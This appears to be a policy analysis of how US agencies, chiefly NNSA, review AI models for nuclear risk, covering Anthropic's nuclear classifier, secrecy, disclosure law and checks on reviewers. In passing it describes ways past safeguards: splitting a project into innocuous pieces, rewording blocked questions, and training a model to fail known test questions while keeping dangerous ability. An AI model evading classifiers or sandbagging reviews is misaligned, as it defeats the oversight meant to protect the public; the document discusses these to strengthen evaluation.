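Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company widened its safety margin for cyber risks because the model had become more capable, so its cyber classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests. A developer might make the same choice about nuclear risk if a cleared review found that a new model was much more helpful than the last one. The developer would then need to know the false-positive rate far more precisely than 80 prompts allow.

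### What NNSA's check validated

Anthropic's staff could have mislabelled some of their own test prompts, because a question that sounds like ordinary reactor engineering to someone without a clearance may worry someone who knows where weapons programmes get stuck. NNSA's check guards against that mistake, and it is the part of the process that most needed cleared experts.

But the check covered only prompts that Anthropic had generated from NNSA's examples, and the classifier was based on NNSA's list. If the examples and the list both omit some route to a weapon, the classifier will probably miss conversations about it, but the score will still be 94.8% because the test contains no prompts that expose the gap.

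The list might have gaps for ordinary reasons. NNSA may have left out some of the most telling indicators because they were too sensitive to share. The red-teamers may have missed some approaches or spent little time on others. The list also grew out of work with models that are now about two years old. People now give AI agents long tasks with files and tools, and someone could split a worrying project into pieces that each look harmless.

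Gaps in the list would make the classifier less effective than its test result implies. Suppose the list covers 80% of the concerning conversations that people actually have, and the classifier catches 94.8% of those, plus 30% of the remainder because they happen to resemble something on the list. Its true detection rate would be 0.8 × 94.8% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 82%. About 18% of concerning conversations would get through, more than three times the 5.2% implied by the test. Outsiders can't tell whether the real coverage is 50%, 80% or 99%, because they can't see the list.

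NNSA could test the classifier for gaps without showing anyone the list. It has a year of conversations in which weapons experts tried to get dangerous help from Claude. It could run a copy of the classifier on a classified system, feed it a few hundred of those conversations, and tell Anthropic only what percentage it flagged. With 200 conversations, the margin of error would be about 5 points, small enough to distinguish 82% from 95%. If the percentage were low, NNSA would know which conversations the classifier had missed and could look for an indicator that was safe to share. Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test, though NNSA may have run one privately.

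As with recalculated DualChem scores, the agency should limit how many results it returns, so that the developer can't work out what is in the secret set. If the classifier visibly blocked questions, users could probe it too by rewording them until one got through, which is a reason to run some of the monitoring silently.

### Whether other developers use it

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

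There appears to be no public report of another developer adopting it, but that is only weak evidence that none has. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says that publications about AI and nuclear threats can themselves create hazards, and that the Forum will release material only after expert review. A company might also prefer not to tell users which filters it runs.

Adoption may be harder than the spokesperson suggested. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the project a "blueprint" for developers to build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", which implies that each company would need its own relationship with the agency. If the indicator list is controlled information, NNSA presumably decides who receives it. A company that received only the finished classifier could run it, but wouldn't know why it flagged a conversation and couldn't easily update it. Each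 company would also need a second step suited to its own users.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published in January, reports that experts at its workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation said it was difficult to make progress on nuclear risk without highly classified information. The Forum has therefore turned from weapons development to the security of civilian nuclear sites, particularly the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of facilities. The update mentions classifiers that "flag keywords" as a possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but doesn't say that any member uses them. The Forum also wants to design tests that need no classified information.

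The Forum bases this choice on the argument from physical barriers, and concludes that guarding facilities better may matter more than restricting what models can say. Its focus on theft also suggests a possible gap in Anthropic's safeguard. Somebody planning a theft might ask about buildings, deliveries and staff without mentioning anything that resembles weapons development, and a classifier built to detect weapons development could easily miss those questions. Facility operators and their regulators, rather than weapons designers, are probably best placed to write indicators for theft.

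### Changes since August 2025

The partnership behind the classifier has been in doubt since the February 2026 break, and neither side appears to have said what happened to the work.

Anthropic could probably keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but it would lose new indicators and review of any revision by people with security clearance. Losing that review could do damage quite soon, because engineers will want to adjust the system as they see false alarms. If they teach it to ignore a type of question that keeps turning out to be harmless, only someone with classified knowledge might recognise that one version of that question is dangerous.

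*Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic was also looking for its own analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These analysts can improve how the company handles flagged conversations day to day, but they can't replace NNSA's check, because even a former weapons scientist must keep government secrets from a new employer.

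It is unclear whether the classifier covers Anthropic's current models. In 2025 the company called it an "experimental addition" to its safeguards, and the summary of the Fable 5.1 system card gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas with extra protections.

The ATOMIC Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, could give this work a legal basis. Under the bill, the Energy Department's laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks before release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) says the programme would also help develop mitigation strategies and technical standards, and Jacobs calls the measures "common-sense guardrails". An aide to Maloy, however, says in KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) that the bill is about research and is "not putting guardrails on" AI.

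The bill would cover developers that have invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or trained models with very large amounts of computing power. It counts the generation of Restricted Data as an "AI nuclear incident". A developer without cleared staff would need something like NNSA's indicator list to know which conversations to report.

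## What the public is told and what can be inferred from it

NNSA gives Anthropic broad metrics and a list of warning signs, but Anthropic publishes very little of this. An outsider who wants to know whether a Claude model could help someone towards a nuclear weapon has to rely mostly on a short standard paragraph and on the company's decision to release the model.

### What the system cards disclose

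In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described its partnership with NNSA and added, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations". The card for Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the paragraph almost word for word in late 2025, and the card for Claude Opus 4.6 included it again in February 2026.

The paragraph describes the partnership rather than the model. It gives no test date or finding, so a reader of the Opus 4.6 card can't tell whether NNSA had examined Opus 4.6. Later cards repeat the paragraph without adding information, so the repetition doesn't strengthen the evidence.

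Anthropic withholds much less about biological risk than about nuclear risk. It did not publish some biological thresholds and results for Opus 4 because it considered them too sensitive, but it gave its complete assessment to the outside groups that tested the model. For nuclear risk, NNSA has the complete assessment and Anthropic sees only a summary.

Government tests of biological risk are harder to follow. CAISI and other US government partners red-teamed Opus 4.6 for a week. According to Anthropic, they assessed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and actionable ideas to biology experts "in a national security context". Anthropic gives no result for this test, although it reports results for its own biological tests in the same part of the card. The CAISI test may be the closest thing in the public record to a cleared biological review, but readers can't tell whether anyone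 used classified knowledge.

The card's nuclear paragraph was under the heading "CBRN evaluations". Anthropic changed that heading to "CB evaluations" in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under its new scaling policy. That card's summary of external testing lists "government organizations" among the groups that tested the model on risks including CBRN, but doesn't name them.

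The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a developer can publish about expert judgements of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic printed the scale its experts used, which runs from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert), and plotted each expert's rating. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, a disagreement that an average would have hidden. NNSA appears never to have published anything similar.

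OpenAI has disclosed more about its nuclear tests than Anthropic, because it ran them itself on unclassified material. For its deep research system, it disclosed the size and general subject of its question set and what the tests couldn't establish. Developers therefore publish the most about unclassified nuclear tests, though these prove the least. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk together. It concluded that its models had detailed technical knowledge in several of these fields but couldn't consistently get a user past the key bottlenecks.

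Outsiders can compare what the companies disclose. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess their transparency and verifiability. Readers can use a comparison like this to spot a missing nuclear result, but not to judge whether an unpublished test was any good.

In May 2024 UK AISI tried a compromise by publishing results for five models under colour code names. Several of them had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. The code names let UK AISI show how far the technology had come without revealing which company's model to use for a weapon. Later that year UK AISI and its US counterpart published joint reports, including biological results, on two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and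 OpenAI's o1. None of these publications covered nuclear weapons.

### What California's law lets developers redact

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Anthropic says the law requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's own framework covers nuclear and biological threats, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes any incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

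Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact material to the extent needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

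A developer could therefore lawfully withhold a classified nuclear result, but it would normally have to acknowledge the omission. It could do this in one sentence, by stating that the government reviewed the model for nuclear risk and that the result has been withheld for national security reasons. Readers would at least learn that a review took place, which they can't learn from a card with no nuclear section.

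Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four categories of catastrophic risk, none of them nuclear. This omission doesn't mean Anthropic has broken the law, because it may report on nuclear risk elsewhere. The report states that the company will use separate documents for any legal requirements that go further. Its contents page lists one item only as "Appendix redacted". Anyone looking for a nuclear result could ask the company which document contains its SB 53 summary for the model in question.

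The five-year rule is also of limited help, because it applies to what the developer has redacted, and Anthropic has only NNSA's broad metrics. The federal government holds the questions, answers and grades, and a Californian official can't demand them.

### The classified cyber benchmark

In 2026 the US government became more secretive about testing AI models, although most of the changes concern cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave three departments 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", working partly through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which is separate from NNSA.

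The Federal Register text limits the benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities". The departments also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models reach it. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The benchmark is only a parallel for nuclear and biological review, because the order assigns no one to test for those weapons. But NNSA's work with Anthropic looks roughly the same from outside, with a secret test, a secret threshold, and results that officials share at their discretion. Cyber results had been fairly open before the order, whereas NNSA's results were never public.

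### The halt to CAISI's reports

About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that many agencies were carrying out the president's AI agenda.

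This change affects biological review because biosecurity is part of CAISI's work. According to Gizmodo, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the report is right, the public lost its main chance to see an official US finding on a model's biological risk, but it lost no information about nuclear risk.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the reported halt in a letter on 30 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued mainly on grounds of competitiveness, saying that open findings help other researchers and American companies, and didn't mention nuclear or biological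 weapons. He referred to "reports" of the halt, so the letter doesn't independently confirm it.

The order clearly lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, but it is less clear about who decides when to share assessments with developers. Budd read it as giving that decision to the director too, but it could also be read as leaving it to the three departments together. A developer that wanted to see its own results might not know whom to ask.

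Budd also praised CAISI for publishing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reports on Chinese models are easier for the government to publish. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so CAISI needs no agreement with the company and has no commercial secrets to protect. Publishing flaws in a rival country's products also suits the administration. If CAISI reported only on Chinese models, readers might conclude that these models were riskier simply because their results were public. It is unclear from the accounts of the halt whether it covered Chinese models.

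The centre has continued to publish. Its partner Scale AI released results from the DualChem benchmark in October 2026, and the centre, by then called CAISSI, released draft guidance on how to measure uplift in November. Neither is an official review of a named American model, and there appears to have been no announcement that the reviews have resumed.

Responsibility for deciding what CAISI publishes may be shifting. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If so, the White House probably has more say over publication than the centre's place in the Commerce Department suggests.

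### The unpublished framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) found that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

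Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the unpublished rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Small developers who haven't seen the rules can't prepare for the review as their larger competitors can. A coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the rules.

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had promptly released 132 pages, but that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Cairncross's office declined in November to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release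 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Marcus describes the framework as a way to evaluate which models can be released. The order is weaker than that description suggests, since it rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The framework could in theory go further than the order, but outsiders cannot check whether it does because it is secret.

As published, the framework applies to models because of their cyber abilities, so it too is only a parallel for nuclear and biological review. It might contain nuclear or biological provisions, but nothing in the public text suggests that it does.

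The lawsuit suggests how a request for NNSA's reviews would go, since officials resisted disclosure even for a voluntary framework, much of which may be procedural. The Act exempts properly classified information and anything that another statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act, requires agencies to withhold. A requester might obtain dates, contracts and staffing records, but would be very unlikely to obtain questions or grades.

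### What publication could give away

Officials have good reasons for keeping the results of tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge secret. One is that anyone can put a weapons question to a commercial model and, if the safeguards fail, get an answer. They usually can't confirm that the answer is right, but NNSA could give them that confirmation if it published its questions and grades.

An overall score reveals less but can still help an attacker. Someone who read that a model answered 95% of NNSA's questions correctly could trust most of what it wrote, but at 58% they would have to check everything. A breakdown by topic would be worse, because it would show which parts of a weapons project the model could reliably help with. It might also reveal which steps the government considers difficult.

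Publishing the test questions can also make later reviews unreliable. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving most of the dangerous ability in place, and the next review would miss it. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but not to withhold the result or the fact that a review took place.

Officials can also argue for secrecy when they are unsure, because they can publish a secret later but can't take back one they have published. This argument is weaker than it sounds because secrecy can also do irreversible harm. If a mistake that was kept secret leads a developer to release the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall those either.

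### What secrecy conceals

One argument against secrecy is that it makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. Opus 4's biological uplift trial had an upper threshold that no result could reach, and outsiders can see this only because Anthropic published the numbers. A cleared review could contain the same kind of mistake, and only the few people allowed to read it could notice.

Testers can also change a threshold. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts used Claude to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be considerably more helpful to meet it. People using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, not far from the old threshold, and those using Opus 4.6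 averaged 6.6.

Neither model crossed either threshold, so the change did not affect the finding. Anthropic said it made the change because the new figure better reflected the obstacles people face when they take a complex protocol into a laboratory. Readers can see both numbers, so they can disagree with that reasoning. They can also see that the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4.6 groups had three, which may explain why the newer model appeared to do worse. If NNSA moved a threshold or shortened a test, the public would not find out.

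Developers also publish doubts about their own tests. Anthropic warned in September that its automated grader for one biological test might reject valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't work, and the company plans to drop the test. If an agency found the same fault in a classified test, it could fix the test without telling the public, and outsiders wouldn't know which earlier findings had depended on the faulty version.

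Secrecy also makes replication difficult. Another laboratory can repeat an unclassified trial if it knows the method, but only people with the right clearance and a need to know can repeat NNSA's tests. Those people may have trained at the same institutions as the original reviewers. Outside assessors with clearances could help, but they would need to be given access.

It is hard to appeal a finding without seeing the reasons for it. A developer that thought NNSA had misjudged its model couldn't examine the grades, and a critic who thought the agency too lenient would have even less information. Appeals are also difficult in the cyber case, because the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court and includes no procedure for challenging the NSA director's decision. The difficulty of appealing would matter much more if Congress made a cleared finding a condition of release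 than it does while the framework is voluntary.

### Which details could be public

Both sides have a stronger case for some kinds of information than for others.

| Information | Danger in publishing it | What readers would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date of the review | Very little | They could tell tested models from untested ones |
| Hours spent, number of testers, whether safeguards were on | Little | They could judge how thorough the review was |
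| Grading scale and general wording of the threshold | Some, if the wording is specific | They could spot a threshold that no model could reach |
| Whether the model crossed the threshold | It could attract attackers to a model that did | They would know the outcome |
| Scores by topic | It would show attackers which advice to trust | They could see where the model is weak |
| Questions, answers and grades | It could confirm secret facts | Other experts could check the grading |

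NNSA has good reason to withhold the information in the last two rows. Withholding the first two is much harder to justify, since they concern how the review was run rather than how weapons work. Even the information in the first row is currently public for at most a couple of early Claude models.

The fourth row is the difficult one because announcing that a model gives serious nuclear uplift would advertise it to people who might misuse it. But Anthropic already says publicly that it treats its leading models as able to help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it releases them with extra safeguards. The same approach could work for nuclear risk if the safeguards were good enough, although a state weapons programme might try more persistently than most users to get around them.

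### What a reassuring statement is worth

A hypothetical example shows how informative the second and third rows could be. Suppose that, before any review, there is a 10% chance that a new model gives serious uplift. If the model is safe, there is a 95% chance that the government or the developer will issue a reassuring statement. How much should that statement reassure anyone?

That depends on how often a dangerous model would get the same statement. If *p* is the initial chance of danger, *s* the chance that a safe model gets the statement and *d* the chance that a dangerous one does, the chance of danger after the statement is

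*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe.

| Chance that a dangerous model gets the statement | Dangerous models reassured about | Safe models reassured about | Chance of danger after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

In the first row, the review can't tell safe models from dangerous ones, so the statement doesn't change the estimated risk. In the second, the review misses half the dangerous models, and the statement roughly halves the estimated risk. In the third, it misses a tenth of them, and the estimated risk falls to about 1.2%.

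The statement could be worded identically in all three cases. A reader who knows only the wording, and thinks the review is equally likely to miss 50% or 10% of dangerous models, should use the average of 30%, which gives a risk of about 3.4%. Publishing the methods wouldn't by itself make the model safer, but it could show the reader whether the risk was nearer 5.5% or 1.2%, and give the reviewers a reason to improve a weak test.

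Some of the most useful details reveal nothing about weapons. They include whether the reviewers had the version of the model without safeguards, enough time for each topic, and a positive control. A reader who learned that the reviewers had none of these should put the chance of a miss much nearer 50% than 10%.

The initial 10% is also an assumption, and people will disagree about it. If the initial chance of serious uplift was 1%, it would fall to about 0.5% after one review and 0.1% after the other. Someone who thinks physical barriers make nuclear uplift unlikely will therefore care less about published methods than someone worried about a state programme.

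### What silence is worth

NNSA's standard paragraph in the cards contains no finding, so it isn't a reassuring statement of this kind. Readers have to draw conclusions from Anthropic's decision to release the model and, later, from the missing nuclear section.

When people expect a statement, they can infer a lot from its absence. In the 50% case above, if the expected reassurance about a model didn't appear, the model would have about a 53% chance of being dangerous. An agency that published only good news would therefore reveal bad news by staying silent.

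Silence about one model reveals nothing only if the same silence applies to every model, including the safe ones. This is the reason for the Energy Department's "no comment" policy. The policy works, but if nobody ever publishes a nuclear result, the public learns nothing new and an initial estimate of 10% stays at 10%.

The omission of nuclear risk from Anthropic's September card is nearly as uninformative, because the new scaling policy or the February break could explain it. If a card would omit nuclear risk 80% of the time for a safe model and 90% of the time for a dangerous one, the omission would raise a 10% chance of danger only to about 11%.

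A developer's actions are slightly better evidence. Anthropic built a nuclear classifier after NNSA's red-teaming, but it could have done so because the agency found something worrying or simply as a precaution. A sudden release delay or a new limit on physics questions would be stronger evidence, especially if it followed a known review. Outsiders would need to know when the review took place, which the agency could disclose without revealing anything about weapons.

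## Checking the reviewers

Even if NNSA published more about its methods, someone with access would still have to check its questions, answers and grades.

### What could bias a government reviewer

The Energy Department tests AI models and also wants to use them. Before the break with Anthropic in February 2026, Claude was available at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory and across the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which according to Axios employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. NNSA can draw on Livermore's specialists for its reviews, so the same person might test a model for dangers and also use it to write code. A laboratory that relies on a model has a reason to hope it passes, since a bad result could delay the next version or damage relations with the supplier. There is no public evidence that this has changed a finding.

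The Commerce Department's testing centre has a similar double role. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy. NIST also tasks the centre with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A finding that a leading American model could help someone build a weapon would make both jobs harder. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

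Reviewers can also be biased towards finding danger. An agency that wants a bigger budget for AI testing has a reason to find risks, and specialists who have spent their careers protecting secrets may overrate how much those secrets matter.

Political pressure is better documented than either kind of bias. President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic over a dispute unrelated to weapons tests, and the testing centre's new director reportedly lost the job after four days. Nobody has shown that these events changed a test result, but a reviewer who watched them would know that an unwelcome finding could have serious consequences.

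Even honest reviewers may find it hard to dispel suspicion when their work is secret. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that people may attribute a company's approval to cronyism or political standing, and may have the same suspicions when the government finds a model unsafe. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that some details of the tests should stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the criteria.

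Errors are also more likely to go uncorrected when one body sets a standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of the June 2026 executive order on cyber testing, which gives both roles to the NSA's director. According to IAPS, a think tank, the director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser. But they all serve the same president, so they are more likely to catch technical mistakes than to resist political pressure.

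NNSA's work with Anthropic involved even fewer separate parties. The agency tested the models, wrote the list of warning signs, and then checked the classifier Anthropic built from that list. No outside body is known to have checked any of this work.

### Who pays the reviewers

Defenders of government review can fairly reply that the developer doesn't pay the reviewers, whereas commercial evaluators often depend on the companies they test. METR, for example, receives computing credits from AI companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. An auditor hired by a company also knows that the company could hire someone else the next year. This problem may soon become more common, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The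 strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also leans towards government testing, at least for now. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The agency running it would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

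Reviewers can also depend on a company for access to its models. Developers take part in the current US reviews voluntarily, so an agency that is too critical could lose access to the next model. Tech Policy Press argues that the Commerce Department's evaluations "are not independent of industry influence", however rigorous they may be. Not relying on developers' fees is an advantage for government reviewers, but it doesn't protect them from this risk or from pressure by their own department or the White House.

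### The possible checkers

| Who checks | What they could see | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside assessors | Questions, answers and grades, if the agency agrees | A summary, if classification officials approve it |
| The Energy Department's inspector general | The department's records and staff | A report with the classified parts removed |
| The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, usually after a request from Congress | A public report, sometimes alongside a classified one |
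| Congressional committees | Briefings and documents, by subpoena if necessary | Hearings, letters and occasionally a report |
| A second government | Whatever the first government shares | Possibly just a sentence of confirmation |

Of these, only outside assessors and a second government are likely to have people who can judge whether an answer about weapons is right. The others are better placed to find out whether someone put pressure on the reviewers.

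### Outside assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the cyber tests. These are private non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The proposal names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

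The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The proposal lists their existing work for the agencies that run the cyber tests as an advantage. That work would let them start quickly, but it also means they would be criticising their own customers.

The idea is harder to apply to nuclear risk, because NNSA oversees the federally funded research centres that know most about nuclear weapons (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia), and the original reviewers may well come from them. NNSA could at least ask one laboratory to check another's work. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapons designs, and their rivalry gives each a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

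NNSA could also use cleared academics. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the classified evidence behind the two laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of US warheads would last. It published a short unclassified summary, concluding that most types of core would last at least 100 years. A summary of that length could also cover the main findings of an AI review.

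The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a new research centre to serve the Commerce Department. The centre could recruit from the same pool as industry, which would ease the shortage of skilled testers. But its proposed tasks include keeping US companies "the trusted source for global AI solutions", so it would have the same conflict as the department between testing the industry and promoting it.

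An outside assessor could check the reviewers' grading by regrading a random sample of answers without seeing the original marks, rather than repeating the whole review. Regrading 100 answers at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. If 10% of all the grades were wrong, the sample would typically contain about ten mistakes.

The direction of the mistakes matters as much as their number. If the assessor disagrees with eight grades, and all eight made the model look safer than it should have, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. If mistakes in each direction were equally likely, all eight would be in the same direction less than 1% of the time (2 × 0.5^8 ≈ 0.8%). The reviewers might still be honest, since they could all have learned the same wrong fact, but the assessor would know to look for what made the mistakes one-sided.

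Regrading can't reveal topics that the original reviewers never tested. To find those, the assessor should write their own list of topics before seeing the reviewers' list, and then compare the two.

### Inspectors general, the GAO and Congress

The Energy Department's inspector general can examine records and interview staff across the department, including at NNSA. An inspector general could find out whether a manager told reviewers to change a grade, or whether the reviewers skipped half the planned tests to meet a deadline. Emails and drafts would often be enough to show either, and the inspector could publish the conclusion without including any weapons information. However, an inspector general wouldn't normally know whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

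But the inspector general is exposed to the same political pressure as the reviewers, and one who investigated pressure from the White House would have good reason to fear dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't order the government to reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

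The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better protected because the president can't dismiss its head. It regularly audits NNSA's weapons programmes, employs people with clearances and publishes unclassified versions of sensitive reports. It could tell the public how many models NNSA has examined, how long each review took and whether the agency followed its own procedures. But a GAO audit often takes a year or more, so it would be better suited to checking the whole review programme than a decision about one model.

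Congressional committees have the strongest powers, because they can demand documents, hold closed hearings and cut budgets. Members can receive classified briefings because of their office, although their staff need clearances. Few members could evaluate a grade, but they could ask why a review ended early. Members' interest depends a lot on party politics. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though they were writing about exports of AI chips.

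A new oversight body would last longer if Congress wrote it into law. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious hacks. The board rested on an executive order and had no power to demand evidence. In January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved it while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a breach of telecoms companies. The board was modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which has a basis in law and has survived for about sixty years.

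### Publishing conclusions from secret work: Huawei

Britain has published yearly conclusions from secret technical work before. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire to look for security flaws in the telecoms equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the staff held high-level UK clearances. A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that the company was in effect policing itself, and the government set up an oversight board in response. A senior government cyber official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and British telecoms companies. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

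From 2015 to 2017 the board reported that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 it gave only "limited assurance", because the centre had found serious shortcomings in Huawei's engineering. In 2019 it reported that Huawei had made no material progress on them. The reports gave the public some specific evidence, for example that one product had contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, which suggests very poor control over the software. The board didn't publish details that would have helped someone attack a network.

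Because the board answered the same question every year, readers could see when its answer changed. NNSA could likewise state each year whether its reviewers had received unprotected models, finished their planned tests and worked without interference. If an answer changed from "yes" to "partly", the public would learn that something had gone wrong without learning what any model could do.

The Huawei case also weakens the argument that independence depends mainly on who pays. Huawei paid for the centre and still received very critical reports, because the staff had clearances and the company didn't control what the board published. Government funding doesn't guarantee equally frank reports if officials can stop publication.

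The head of the board also led the agency that guided the centre's technical work, so the government was partly checking itself. The centre couldn't confirm that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Someone reviewing an AI developer's weapons risk findings may likewise not know whether the model tested is the one the developer released. The board also couldn't make Huawei fix its engineering. When Britain decided in July 2020 to remove the company from its 5G networks, the government cited new US sanctions rather than the board's findings.

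### Criticising a method in public: bioterrorism

The National Academies' 2008 report on bioterrorism shows that outside scientists can find serious faults in a sensitive assessment by examining its method. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used a computer model to rank the risks from 28 biological agents. The department asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the method. In an unclassified report, their committee recommended against using the 2006 assessment for decisions until the department had corrected its faults.

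The committee found the documentation so incomplete that independent scientists couldn't have reproduced the results. It also objected to how the model handled terrorists' choices. Experts had assigned a probability to each choice, as engineers might for equipment failures, but an attacker who learns that a country has stockpiled one vaccine may choose a different disease. The model was also needlessly complicated, which made such faults harder to notice.

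A committee could criticise NNSA's method in the same way. It would need to know how reviewers choose topics, grade answers, combine the grades and decide that a model has crossed a threshold. NNSA could describe much of this without including any weapons questions. From that description alone, the committee could still find a threshold that no model could reach, or a formula that let a good result on an easy topic cancel out an alarming one.

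The report couldn't establish whether the graders knew the right answers or followed the method in practice. It also appeared two years after the assessment it criticised. A similar delay would make a committee useless for decisions about individual AI models, but NNSA presumably changes its methods less often than Anthropic changes Claude, so one thorough public critique could improve several years of reviews.

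### Confirmation by a second government

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but gave no details. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against the standards meant to replace today's encryption, so readers couldn't tell whether the warning was about that research.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) answered that question the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), a report for The Record, quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said the discovery affected algorithms currently in use and was separate from the research Anthropic had published. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether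 the threat involved quantum computers. He said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

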